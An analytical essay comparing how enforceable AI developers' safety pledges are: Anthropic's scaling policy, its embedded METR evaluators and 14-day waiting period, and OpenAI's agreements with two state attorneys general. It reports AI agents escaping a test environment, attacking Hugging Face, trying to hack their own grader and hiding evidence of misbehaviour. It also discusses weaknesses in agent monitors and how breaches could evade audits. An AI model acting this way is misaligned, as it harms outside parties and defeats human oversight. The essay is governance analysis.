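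Gallagher cites Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht, who predicted in July 2024 that companies would discard scaling policies once they became inconvenient, because the investors who pay for expensive training runs would not tolerate lower returns. Gallagher thinks that the policy failed because it applied only to Anthropic, and that nothing stops a company from weakening its commitments. Other critics felt misled, because Anthropic employees had told them that the policy was a firm commitment and that they should hold the company to it. GovAI was more sympathetic. It preferred that a company be honest about its constraints rather than make promises it would not keep, but it worried that other developers would use the change as an excuse.

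Events in late 2026 offer some evidence for Karnofsky's view. In August, Anthropic reported that AI had accelerated its progress by less than a factor of two, which put it below the threshold for automated research. The nonprofit evaluator METR examined the unredacted report and published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) on November 5. METR agreed that the risks from the models Anthropic had in July were low, but thought it plausible that the company had already crossed the threshold by then. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from Anthropic's private figures. Most of the relevant researchers at both organizations nevertheless leaned toward thinking that Anthropic had not yet crossed the threshold.

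On November 10, Anthropic disclosed in an amended filing for its stock market listing that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models. The current wording covers expected as well as observed acceleration, so Anthropic did not have to wait for proof. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page, and Anthropic did not specify in the filing which future models it meant or how fast it expected them to accelerate progress.

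Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026) reports that on November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed the start of its next model's training by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security. Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the essay that announced the delay, Amodei (2026) described Anthropic's recent measures as voluntary and unilateral.

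Anthropic admitted to crossing a threshold when its policy no longer required it to pause for doing so, and then paused anyway. This is what we would expect if Karnofsky's argument is right. But nobody can know what Anthropic would have declared under the old policy, and given METR's doubts about July, the admission may have come months late. Anthropic can also end the delay whenever it wants. If a competitor releases something impressive over Christmas, no outsider could use the Responsible Scaling Policy to make Anthropic wait until January.

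### Escape clauses at other developers

OpenAI and Google DeepMind had accounted for competitors' behavior in their frameworks before Anthropic rewrote its own. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, the company may lower its safeguards if another developer releases a system with dangerous capabilities and without comparable protections. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change publicly, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework is looser because it has no such list of conditions. Under it, the company's adoption of the protocols may depend on whether others adopt similar ones.

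OpenAI's clause starts with a duty that a rival's bad conduct can relax, while Anthropic's appendix creates no duty to delay unless its rivals are far behind or behave well. The difference matters most when nobody is sure what the rivals are doing. OpenAI would then have to keep its safeguards, because it could not confirm that a rival had released a dangerous system without them. Anthropic would not have to delay, because it would lack the strong evidence the appendix requires. Anthropic concedes that it often won't have enough information to tell.

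A company can also avoid a rule it has set by deciding that the rule does not apply. xAI's framework of August 2025 set an exact limit, barring deployment of any model that lied more than 50% of the time on a test called MASK. Gallagher reports that a week later xAI released a coding model that scored 71.9% and said the limit was not meant for coding models. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex as its first model with "High" capability in cybersecurity, a rating that seemed to require safeguards against misalignment. OpenAI replied that its wording was ambiguous and that it had meant the rule only for models that could also act on their own over long periods. Two outside commentators found the wording clear, but no independent body could settle the matter before the release.

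Most frameworks were weak to begin with. In December 2025, the nonprofit SaferAI scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%, and a company that combined the best practices of all twelve would have scored only 52%. The companies generally did not set numerical limits on the risk they would accept or specify the capabilities at which they would pause development. The scores measure the written frameworks, not the companies' behavior. They predate version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, so Anthropic's score is for a framework that still included its promise to pause.

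### The case for flexibility

Anthropic has always called its policy a living document, and there is a good argument for keeping it that way. A detailed promise about a technology that nobody understands yet may require the wrong thing. In 2023, Anthropic promised to test for a margin that nobody could measure, on a timetable that made the tests worse. It also treated a model's ability to copy itself as a reason for costly safeguards, which it later thought unnecessary. A company bound to that text would have wasted effort it could have put into addressing real dangers.

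These examples mostly concern tests and methods, where the company did learn something. The 2026 change in version 3.0, by contrast, concerned competition, a problem that Hermle and Leicht had described two years earlier and that Anthropic's own text had allowed for. If Anthropic is right that a lone pause would make the world less safe, the original promise was a mistake and the company was right to drop it. But a company that merely wanted to keep up with its rivals would make the same argument, and its managers might sincerely believe it. Outsiders cannot easily tell these two cases apart, and the managers may not be able to either.

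A better amendment rule could leave Anthropic free to change its tests but require someone else's consent to weaken a safeguard or remove a duty to pause. The Long-Term Benefit Trust is an obvious candidate to give that consent. It already has a veto over outside reviewers, but Anthropic only has to consult it about the policy itself. The Trust might not be independent enough, though. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the company's stock market filing that the founders and employees together can overrule it.

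The Beth Din of America has also revised its prenuptial agreement several times, but each new form applies only to couples who sign it. A husband who prefers the newer terms needs his wife's agreement to adopt them, whereas Anthropic's board could replace the company's promise to pause for everyone at once.

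## Anthropic's embedded evaluators and its 14-day waiting period

Anthropic judged its own compliance with the Responsible Scaling Policy, and outsiders mostly had to take its word for what its models could do. In September 2026, about seven months after it withdrew the promise to pause, the company offered to admit embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a developer with access close to an employee's. They can see far more of Anthropic than a beth din sees of a marriage, but they cannot order the company to do anything.

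In November, Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days after training a new frontier model before using it to help build better ones. Embedded evaluators might check whether it keeps this promise.

### The September proposal

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that, since roughly that summer, AI had been advancing much faster because it was helping to build its own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second was an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack, including Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and tried to hack into the system that graded them. The damage was small, but Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet.

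He proposed that every frontier developer accept embedded evaluators, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and that democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Most of this depends on others, but Anthropic immediately committed to the evaluators and called on governments to require them at other companies.

Under the proposal, evaluators would check that a company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of its models and training methods. Amodei considered this the key step for verifying any promise about pace, and cited the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks.

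Embedding evaluators is a sensible place to start. An evaluator trusted by rival firms could make their capabilities less hidden, which Fudenberg and Koh's model suggests would help them sustain a slower pace. But Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, questioned whether the industry should police itself at all, and pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. A slowdown that kept the companies in their current order would benefit Anthropic. That suspicion applies less to the evaluators, since Anthropic accepted them without waiting for anyone else.

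### Who the evaluators are and who pays them

The first embedded team came from METR, which had already reviewed several of Anthropic's Risk Reports, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026). Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment, a workspace and access to its internal tools. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that METR can publish its conclusions without an Anthropic veto. But Anthropic can require METR to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

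Anthropic says it wants this arrangement because it should be publicly accountable for its decisions but cannot publish everything behind them. Some of the information would help malicious actors, and some, such as details about computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. An evaluator can examine the secret evidence and publish a reasoned conclusion. Anthropic has no veto, which matters because readers would learn little from favorable reports if it could suppress unfavorable ones.

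The consulting firm Accenture has a separate role. Its AI business, Faculty, leads the work, which includes red-teaming models, assessing their alignment and testing their safeguards. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks. Anthropic has held early discussions with several other organizations, including Hugging Face.

The evaluators have different financial arrangements. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that it takes no compensation for its assessments, although developers give it access and free tokens, the units of text used to meter model use. Accenture and Anthropic each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building evaluation capacity, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Anthropic acknowledged that nobody had yet settled how to fund independent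 evaluation, what evaluators should be allowed to see or how they should report it.

By Anthropic's own standard, evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally. METR seems closer to meeting this standard than Accenture, which earns part of its revenue by helping businesses and governments deploy AI. But Accenture is large enough to survive a dispute with Anthropic.

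METR and Anthropic probably have some kind of contract. METR describes the company's right to redact and its own right to disclose redactions, which sound negotiated. The law firm Neal & Leroy (2026) advised METR on negotiating the agreement for an earlier pilot in 2026, in which METR assessed risks at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI.

But a contract about confidentiality and publication does not necessarily require Anthropic to keep its evaluators. Amodei had called the commitment unilateral, and at the end of November he still described Anthropic's voluntary measures as steps "we hope to formalize over time." It is unclear whether Anthropic would have to give notice before ending METR's access, or whether METR could object. Without evidence to the contrary, it is safest to assume that Anthropic can end the access whenever it likes.

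### An unwelcome finding

Between August 12 and October 29, METR staff worked at Anthropic to study how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts their combined effort at about two and a half full-time people. They conducted about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use.

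The evaluators concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate was rough, and they would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. They guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's public Risk Report in August put AI's effect on the company's progress at less than a factor of two, but the private version expressed less certainty. Its central estimate was just below two, and it said "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two." Only someone who read both versions could have noticed the difference, and this is the best evidence so far that evaluators with deep access are worth having.

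The public still could not check METR's work. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a note that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said it was removing "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." METR could state its main conclusions and list the kinds of evidence it could not discuss. But it wrote that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have read it differently.

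METR's findings may have helped lead Anthropic to admit, a few days later, that it had met its threshold for automated research, and to delay its next model. But METR could not require either step, and it would have had no recourse if Anthropic had disagreed and carried on.

### Is METR independent enough?

A month before Anthropic announced the six-person team, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. The essay's main objection is that METR is too close to the AI companies. METR had disclosed that some of its staff had strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it worked out of a research center that also hosted some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with similar ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

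Gyges also traces METR's funding. Coefficient Giving, a large funder of nonprofit work on AI, gets most of its money from investors in Anthropic. Its former chief executive, Karnofsky, led the rewriting of Anthropic's policy and is married to the company's president, Daniela Amodei. Coefficient Giving funded the organization that METR split off from, as well as a program at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, that later gave METR $10 million. Gyges suspects a tacit understanding that the money would end up at METR, but admits having no proof. The free tokens are another concern, because tokens are the main product AI companies sell and the free ones could be worth millions of dollars.

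The $10 million is a fairly small part of METR's budget if its other donors pay what they have promised. METR's *Updates* page records commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026. It would help to know how much of that came from people with a stake in Anthropic.

METR also published a finding that made Anthropic's public report look too reassuring while the company was preparing to list its shares. This is some evidence of METR's independence, since a captured evaluator might have avoided publishing it. But investors may have been pleased to hear that Anthropic was improving its models twice as fast, which weakens the evidence.

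Gyges's complaint about numbers is harder to answer. METR told the press it had about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. Six people can investigate one question well, as METR did with research speed, but they cannot watch a whole company. The money Anthropic and Accenture plan to spend could eventually fund more evaluators, but it would also make evaluation more dependent on the companies paying for it.

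Gyges ranks METR's lack of authority last among the objections, but it is probably the most serious one for a promise that is meant to be binding. METR's staff know that "if they don't play nice they can simply be kicked out," whereas a bank cannot dismiss its regulator. Gyges thinks Anthropic could at least have signed an agreement that gave a real auditor enforceable powers beyond the right to publish.

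METR would probably not dispute that description of its powers. In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, a post that predates the arrangement, it said it did not intend to claim that it had audited anything or provided meaningful oversight. Gyges calls Amodei's comparison with bank supervisors a malicious lie, which seems too harsh, since Amodei offered it as a precedent for placing outsiders among employees and also asked governments to make the practice compulsory. Still, anyone who took the comparison literally would have expected an evaluator that Anthropic could not dismiss.

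Expelling METR would embarrass Anthropic, and METR could presumably tell the public about it. If Anthropic wanted less scrutiny, it could more quietly restrict access to one project or let an assessment end without starting another. METR would then have to decide whether to protest publicly over a small loss of access and risk losing the rest.

### Has OpenAI followed?

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded favorably to the September essay, as Karpf notes, and so did Elon Musk. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that OpenAI echoed Amodei's call for guardrails when he published his second essay in November.

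There is less evidence of what OpenAI has done. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, had spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its agents for misalignment and had found several new vulnerabilities. This access was valuable, but Anthropic had allowed a similar three-week test in March, well before it had embedded evaluators. It is unclear whether OpenAI has given any outside team the continuing access that Amodei proposed.

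### The waiting period

Amodei announced the 14-day pledge on November 30 in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Whenever Anthropic trains a model that advances the frontier, it will wait two weeks before using it for research meant to make future models more capable. Anthropic adopted the rule "as an experiment," according to the essay as quoted in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026).

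Amodei wants to prevent what he calls full recursive self-improvement, in which each model builds the next without human intervention or understanding. A ban on all use of AI in AI research would go too far, because companies have for years used models for mundane jobs such as writing code to filter data. A waiting period keeps the newest model out of all capabilities research for a while but leaves older ones available, so no one has to decide which jobs are dangerous.

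Amodei suggests that the law initially require a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could increase substantially. Anthropic's own 14-day period is less than a quarter of the minimum it wants Congress to impose, although *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company may lengthen it.

The six-week delay to the next model's pretraining, the first major stage of training, is a bigger sacrifice. Amodei called it "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The company wanted time to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, and was not responding to an accident. It will wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its progress in January. It is also moving more than 100 staff, including some of its most senior capabilities leads, to alignment,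 security and safeguards work.

Häggström finds 14 days so inadequate that he is nearly speechless. He imagines that after six more generations of Claude, Anthropic could no longer stop AI. The 14-day waiting periods would then add a total of 84 days, while waiting periods of 60 to 90 days would add 360 to 540.

Even 84 days is generous, as Häggström realizes, because it assumes that progress stops during each wait. In practice, Anthropic's researchers would carry on with the previous model. Suppose the new model would make their research s times as fast. In 14 days with the old model, they do work that would have taken 14/s days with the new one, so the wait costs them

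14 × (1 − 1/s) days

If the new model would speed up research by a quarter, s is 1.25 and Anthropic loses 2.8 days per model, or about 17 days over six generations. With a 90-day period, it would lose 18 days per model. The loss grows with s, so the rule at least slows Anthropic most when a new model would accelerate research most. But the loss cannot exceed 14 days per model, however powerful the model is.

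The waiting period may be more useful as time for testing. Outside evaluators have often had two weeks or less with a new model before its release. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* lists two weeks for METR's work on OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and about one week for most of its work on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Two weeks would let evaluators run similar tests before a model starts to shape its successor. However, the pledge does not require Anthropic to wait for the results before using the model in research. If the tests went badly on day 13, Anthropic could still start using the model on day 15 without breaking the pledge.

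Competition is the main reason Anthropic has not gone further. Häggström thinks Amodei won't adopt the longer wait unless OpenAI and other rivals guarantee they will too. Amodei also hopes that rivals will copy good practices voluntarily. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and says those companies then become much more interested. If that works for waiting periods, a short one at several companies could achieve more than a long one at Anthropic alone. The early signs are not encouraging. Constantin notes that only the day before, Google DeepMind had credited self-improvement for its Gemini model's recent leap.

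Häggström rejects this reasoning. He believes that a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay that, whatever its competitors do, and he wants Anthropic to stop unilaterally. Amodei considers a halt infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. But he writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely.

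Other critics' views are closer to Häggström's than to Amodei's. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, calls Amodei's essay a step in the right direction but wants a pause as soon as possible, followed by an attempt at an international deal. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, considers even Anthropic's idea of best practice "woefully inadequate."

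Their disagreement with Amodei is mostly about how dangerous the next few years are, and no pledge can settle that. But a 14-day rule could be a worthwhile experiment if it shows whether outsiders can verify such a promise, because verifying a 90-day rule would raise the same problems.

### Could an evaluator catch a breach?

To find a breach, an evaluator must know when the 14 days began, whether the model advanced the frontier, and what people used it for. The start date may not be obvious because training has several stages. If Anthropic counted from the end of pretraining and then spent three weeks refining the model, the waiting period would end before the model was ready to use.

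It is also hard to classify uses of the model by purpose. Suppose an engineer asks the new model to speed up the software that runs safety tests, and a colleague uses the same improvement to train the next model faster. The engineer was doing safety research and the colleague never touched the new model, but it still helped build its successor. So far, Anthropic seems to be the one deciding whether such indirect help counts.

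A blatant breach would be easier to find than a small one. If a capabilities team used the model all week, records of who used it and for what would probably show this, and METR has already studied Anthropic's internal data on AI use. A small breach could escape a spot check. Suppose staff run 10,000 sessions with the new model during the 14 days, and 50 of them are capabilities research. An evaluator who reads 200 sessions at random has about a 64% chance of seeing at least one of those 50. If half of the 50 look like legitimate safety work, the chance of catching one falls to about 40%. An automated search of all the records should be much more likely to catch a small breach, provided the records are complete.

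An evaluator might miss a breach by an agent that used the new model without any manager's knowledge. In its March test, METR found several new vulnerabilities in the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its agents. In October it warned that AI systems were starting to cover up evidence of misbehavior.

METR would also have to be able to report what it found. For the November reports, Anthropic could redact "any non-public information," which would include a breach that METR discovered in internal records. Anthropic let METR state its main conclusions freely, so it might well allow a plain statement that it had broken its promise. If it did not, METR could disclose that something had been redacted. But Anthropic already redacts a great deal to protect trade secrets, and readers would have trouble telling whether a redaction hid a breach or a trade secret. Anthropic could easily remove this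 doubt by guaranteeing that evaluators may always say whether it kept the waiting period.

### The evaluator and the beth din

In *Esther L.*, the beth din counted 407 days of unpaid support, and a court turned its award into a judgment. If METR counted 10 days of forbidden research, it could publish the number. Good access raises q, the chance of proving a breach, but Anthropic would owe nothing for one, as in the White House pledges. METR can, however, make a breach more damaging to Anthropic's reputation. That may be enough to deter a company that recruits staff on its record of responsible behavior, at least while the gain from cheating is small.

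A beth din is not especially independent by an accountant's standards either, since its judges may know the couple's families and it charges for its time. But the husband accepted the panel before he knew which side it would take, and the agreement requires a spouse who breaks it to pay the other's enforcement costs. Anthropic chose its own evaluators, supplies METR's tokens, and shares the cost of Accenture's work.

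The beth din and Anthropic's embedded evaluators differ most in whether the party under review can remove them. A husband who dislikes the beth din's view of his case cannot replace it. The beth din can also rule without him if he stays away, whereas an evaluator without access to Anthropic's offices and records has very little to assess.

Because METR depends on access, giving it a beth din's powers would also be risky. A beth din needs few facts, chiefly when the couple separated and whether the husband has given the get, and a wife can supply most of them. METR needs engineers to explain confusing records and admit mistakes, and engineers may say less to an evaluator that can fine their employer. METR could instead establish only the facts, while a separate arbitrator decides what Anthropic owes.

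## OpenAI's promises to two state attorneys general

A state attorney general can sue a company that breaks its word, while an evaluator like METR can only report it. In October 2025, OpenAI made promises about safety and control to the attorneys general of Delaware, where it is incorporated, and California, where it has its headquarters. About a year later, California took OpenAI to court after the company's AI agents broke into another company's systems.

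OpenAI's best-known earlier promise had no such official behind it.

### The promise to step aside

In 2018, OpenAI published a Charter for developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI worried that the last stage of development could become a race with no time for safety. It said it would stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years."

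This clause applies when OpenAI is behind, whereas Anthropic's current promise to delay applies mainly when Anthropic is well ahead. A company that is behind gives up less by stopping, but it may also be more tempted to gamble, like the lagging players in the laboratory race.

OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* cites the clause as part of a structure meant to align the company's incentives with a good outcome. A clause can do that only if ignoring it has consequences for the company. OpenAI would decide for itself whether a rival was safety-conscious and close to AGI, and would owe nothing if it decided wrongly. It would also have to negotiate terms with the rival, and courts generally don't enforce an agreement to agree later.

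Feedbagel's *OpenAI's Charter Commitment to Surrender AGI Race to Safety-Focused Competitors* summarizes a post arguing that OpenAI should already have stepped aside for Anthropic, whose culture and technical approach make it the kind of project the Charter describes. It would probably be harder to show that Anthropic was also close to AGI and likely to get there first, as the Charter's test requires, because the leading companies are so close together.

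It is also unclear whether the promise still stands. Euronews (2026) reported in April that OpenAI's new principles no longer included it, but the Charter was still on the company's website in June. According to Gioino (2026), OpenAI changed its mission statement six times in nine years and, among other changes, removed the word "safely."

### What OpenAI agreed to in 2025

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity" (Delaware Department of Justice, *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization*, 2025). This partly solves the problem of standing, because the attorney general can sue on behalf of people who could not sue for themselves.

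Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, began a review in October 2024, after news that OpenAI planned to become a for-profit company. The original plan would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. After Jennings and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, pressed the company, it proposed that the nonprofit would control a public benefit corporation, which is a for-profit company with a stated public purpose.

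The two attorneys general could ask for more because OpenAI wanted them not to object. A rabbi who refuses to perform a wedding without a prenuptial agreement has the same kind of leverage, and loses it once the couple are married. Jennings issued a Statement of No Objection on October 28, 2025, in return for a list of commitments. Bonta's office signed a contract with OpenAI, the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), dated October 27.

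Both agreements leave the nonprofit with the sole power to appoint the company's directors, and the power to remove them. These powers come from a special class of shares, so the nonprofit does not need to own most of the company. Changes to the company's mission and any sale of its major assets also need the nonprofit's approval. But under the California agreement, these rights last only as long as the nonprofit keeps the special shares, and its own board decides whether to give up those shares.

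The same people can also sit on the boards of both the nonprofit and the company. OpenAI agreed only that, within a year, at least two of the nonprofit's directors would not sit on the company's board. Those who serve on both must take annual training on their duties to each board, which seems a modest safeguard against people supervising themselves.

On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. This could matter a great deal because it rules out the usual argument that delaying a product would hurt investors. But a director could still argue that the mission requires OpenAI to stay ahead of less careful rivals, much as Anthropic argued when it withdrew its promise to pause.

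The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can require changes to reduce a risk and can halt the release of a model, even one that the company's own risk thresholds would allow. Its chair, who was Zico Kolter when the restructuring took effect, cannot sit on the company's board but can attend all its meetings. Neither agreement sets a level of danger at which the committee must use its powers. If it let a dangerous model through, an attorney general would have to show that its members had neglected their duties, which is much harder than showing that they had failed to act at a fixed limit.

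Under the California agreement, the nonprofit must give the attorney general 21 days' written notice before it consents to any of four changes:

- a change in who controls the company;
- a change to the company's mission;
- a loss of the nonprofit's right to appoint directors, or a material reduction in its other rights as holder of the special shares;
- a move of either headquarters out of California.

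The notice does not count until it includes all the material facts. The attorney general can hire experts to review the change, and the nonprofit must pay their reasonable costs. OpenAI must also notify him before any material change to the safety committee's authority. He cannot veto any of these changes, so he would have to persuade a court to stop one he opposed. Delaware also negotiated advance notice of significant governance changes.

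OpenAI also agreed with California that the new company would publish the 2018 Charter. Taking down the Charter's web page would arguably break that promise, but adding new principles elsewhere on the site might not. OpenAI went further with Delaware, committing the company to use the Charter's principles to carry out its mission. Jennings or a successor could argue that those principles include the promise to step aside. OpenAI would presumably answer that no rival has met the conditions.

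### What either office can do about a breach

The California agreement has several features of an ordinary contract. In exchange for OpenAI's promises, Bonta agreed not to object to the restructuring. Disputes go to the San Francisco Superior Court, and neither side can end the agreement without the other's written consent. But it contains no liquidated damages or other penalty. If OpenAI broke a promise, the state would have to ask the judge to order it to comply or prove a financial loss, which would be hard to do if the broken promise were to give three weeks' notice of a new mission.

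Bonta also relied on OpenAI's information being accurate and reserved all his other rights. If he found that the company had misled him, he might argue that he was free to object after all. But by then OpenAI would have restructured and issued shares to investors. Bloomberg Law's *Musk Lawyer Vows Legal Fight to Unwind OpenAI Restructuring* (2025) put Microsoft's stake alone at 27%. A court would probably be reluctant to undo the restructuring because of a broken promise about notice.

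Delaware's announcement does not mention a remedy. Jennings spoke of an "ongoing duty to hold OpenAI accountable," and would presumably use her ordinary powers over nonprofits.

| | 2018 Charter clause | Delaware commitments | California agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other party | Nobody in particular | The attorney general, for the nonprofit's beneficiaries | The attorney general, for the people of California |
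| Trigger | A safety-conscious rival close to AGI | For notice, a significant governance change; for halting a release, none | For notice, the listed changes; for halting a release, none |
| Judge | OpenAI | None named in the announcement | The San Francisco Superior Court |
| Remedy | None | None named in the announcement | None fixed in advance |
| Power to collect | None | The attorney general's general powers | Court orders |
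| Amendment lock | None | Advance notice | Both sides must consent to end the agreement, but the nonprofit can approve some major changes after 21 days' notice |

Of the AI pledges discussed so far, California's agreement comes closest to a binding promise, but its binding terms mostly concern who makes decisions at OpenAI. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) counted 20 concessions to the two states and called the result a substantial improvement on the original plan, though still contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission.

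### Who else can enforce the founding promises?

Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI and a donor to it, sued the company and Sam Altman over its move away from its original nonprofit purpose. His lawyer dismissed the 2025 agreements as a hasty deal that could not "sanitize" unlawful conduct. A jury rejected the $150 billion suit in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). The verdict sets no precedent, so it does not settle whether another donor could enforce a founding promise, but few donors are likely to try after a founder with Musk's money and lawyers lost.

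Musk had also brought Bonta into the case. According to MLex's *California AG Bonta asks to be dismissed from Musk-OpenAI US lawsuit* (2025), Bonta asked the judge to dismiss him from it, partly because the Eleventh Amendment generally shields states from suits in federal court. Bonta wanted to keep his freedom to decide whether and when to act against OpenAI.

Everyone else can only ask Bonta to act. During the Musk trial, a coalition of more than 50 labor, philanthropic and civic groups urged him to revisit his deal, citing new evidence that OpenAI had abandoned its charitable mission, in a letter announced in the Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026). ArcaMax reported that the coalition also alleged self-dealing, because OpenAI insiders owned shares in Cerebras, a company that OpenAI does business with. OpenAI itself wrote to Bonta in April 2026 to complain about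 Musk's conduct, and his office replied only that it was reviewing the letter.

### California's lawsuit

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of experimental models when its agents escaped the test environment. About 700 of them attacked Hugging Face over roughly two and a half days. Hugging Face concluded that the agents had been looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test and found that they had accessed five customer datasets.

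Fifteen states led by Iowa demanded an explanation from OpenAI in early August. Bonta announced an investigation in September, served a subpoena on September 30 and sued on November 16. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the suit rests on California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and its public nuisance law, which covers interference with rights that a community shares.

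The state's case is partly about broken assurances. In the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, Bonta alleges that OpenAI told the public it tested dangerous models under strict control while ignoring signs for weeks that agents were getting out. He says the company learned of the attack only days later, when Hugging Face told it. OpenAI also admitted to his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27.

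OpenAI disputes the picture these allegations give. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, that the suit seemed to single out OpenAI over a challenge every major lab has identified. He said the company had published detailed reports, strengthened its safeguards and cooperated with Bonta's office. He has a point about the industry, since Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed that models got beyond their test environments. But other labs' incidents don't excuse OpenAI's, and no other lab's agents are known to have attacked an outside company on this scale.

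Bonta's complaint cites the unfair competition and nuisance statutes as its legal basis, not the 2025 agreement, which its opening paragraphs do not mention. The agreement would have been an awkward basis anyway. The committee's power to halt a release could not have stopped an attack by models that OpenAI had not released. The committee could have demanded safer testing but was not obliged to. The closest term in the agreement is a promise to keep taking measures to mitigate "risks to teens and others," which gives a judge little guidance on how secure a test environment must be.

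A state doesn't need an agreement to sue, either. Florida, which had none, sued OpenAI in June 2026 over harm to ChatGPT's users, and at least eight states had brought such cases by the time California filed its own. California's agreement mainly adds access to information. Senior company staff must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter, and members of a nonprofit board committee twice a year. Yet Bonta complains that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with little beyond blog posts, other public material and redacted messages. If he is right, a year under the agreement had not given him the facts he wanted.

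Lawsuits based on public assurances could also lead developers to promise less, because a company that says little about its safety practices is harder to sue for misleading people about them.

### An attorney general and a wife

A wife decides for herself whether to enforce the prenuptial agreement, and she has strong reasons to. An attorney general has many other cases and a limited budget, and may consider a breach too minor to pursue or settle for a promise to do better. An attorney general also answers to voters, who may care more about jobs than about the terms of a nonprofit's charter.

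The California agreement shows how these interests mix. It begins with praise for OpenAI for creating thousands of jobs and more than $1 billion a year in economic benefits for the state, and its first numbered term is about keeping the company's headquarters there. A company that can threaten to move has some influence over the official who supervises it, although Bonta sued OpenAI anyway.

An attorney general has a stronger bargaining position than a wife in other respects. OpenAI has nothing he personally needs as badly as she needs the get, so it cannot easily wear him down until he waives its obligations. The agreement is also with the state and will remain in force after he leaves office, whereas the 2023 White House pledge lost its advocates when the administration changed.

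California's attorney general can also ask for far more than a daily payment. The state is asking the court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged practices, return money it obtained improperly and surrender any profits it made from them. It is also seeking $2,500 for every proven violation from each of the two defendants, OpenAI's nonprofit and its company. The contract rule against penalties does not apply to this sum because the legislature set it by statute.

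The total depends on what counts as a violation. If the court counted 80 losses of control as one violation each, the two defendants would owe $400,000 between them, which is trivial for OpenAI. If it instead counted one violation for each person who read a misleading statement, and a million people had read it, they would owe $5 billion.

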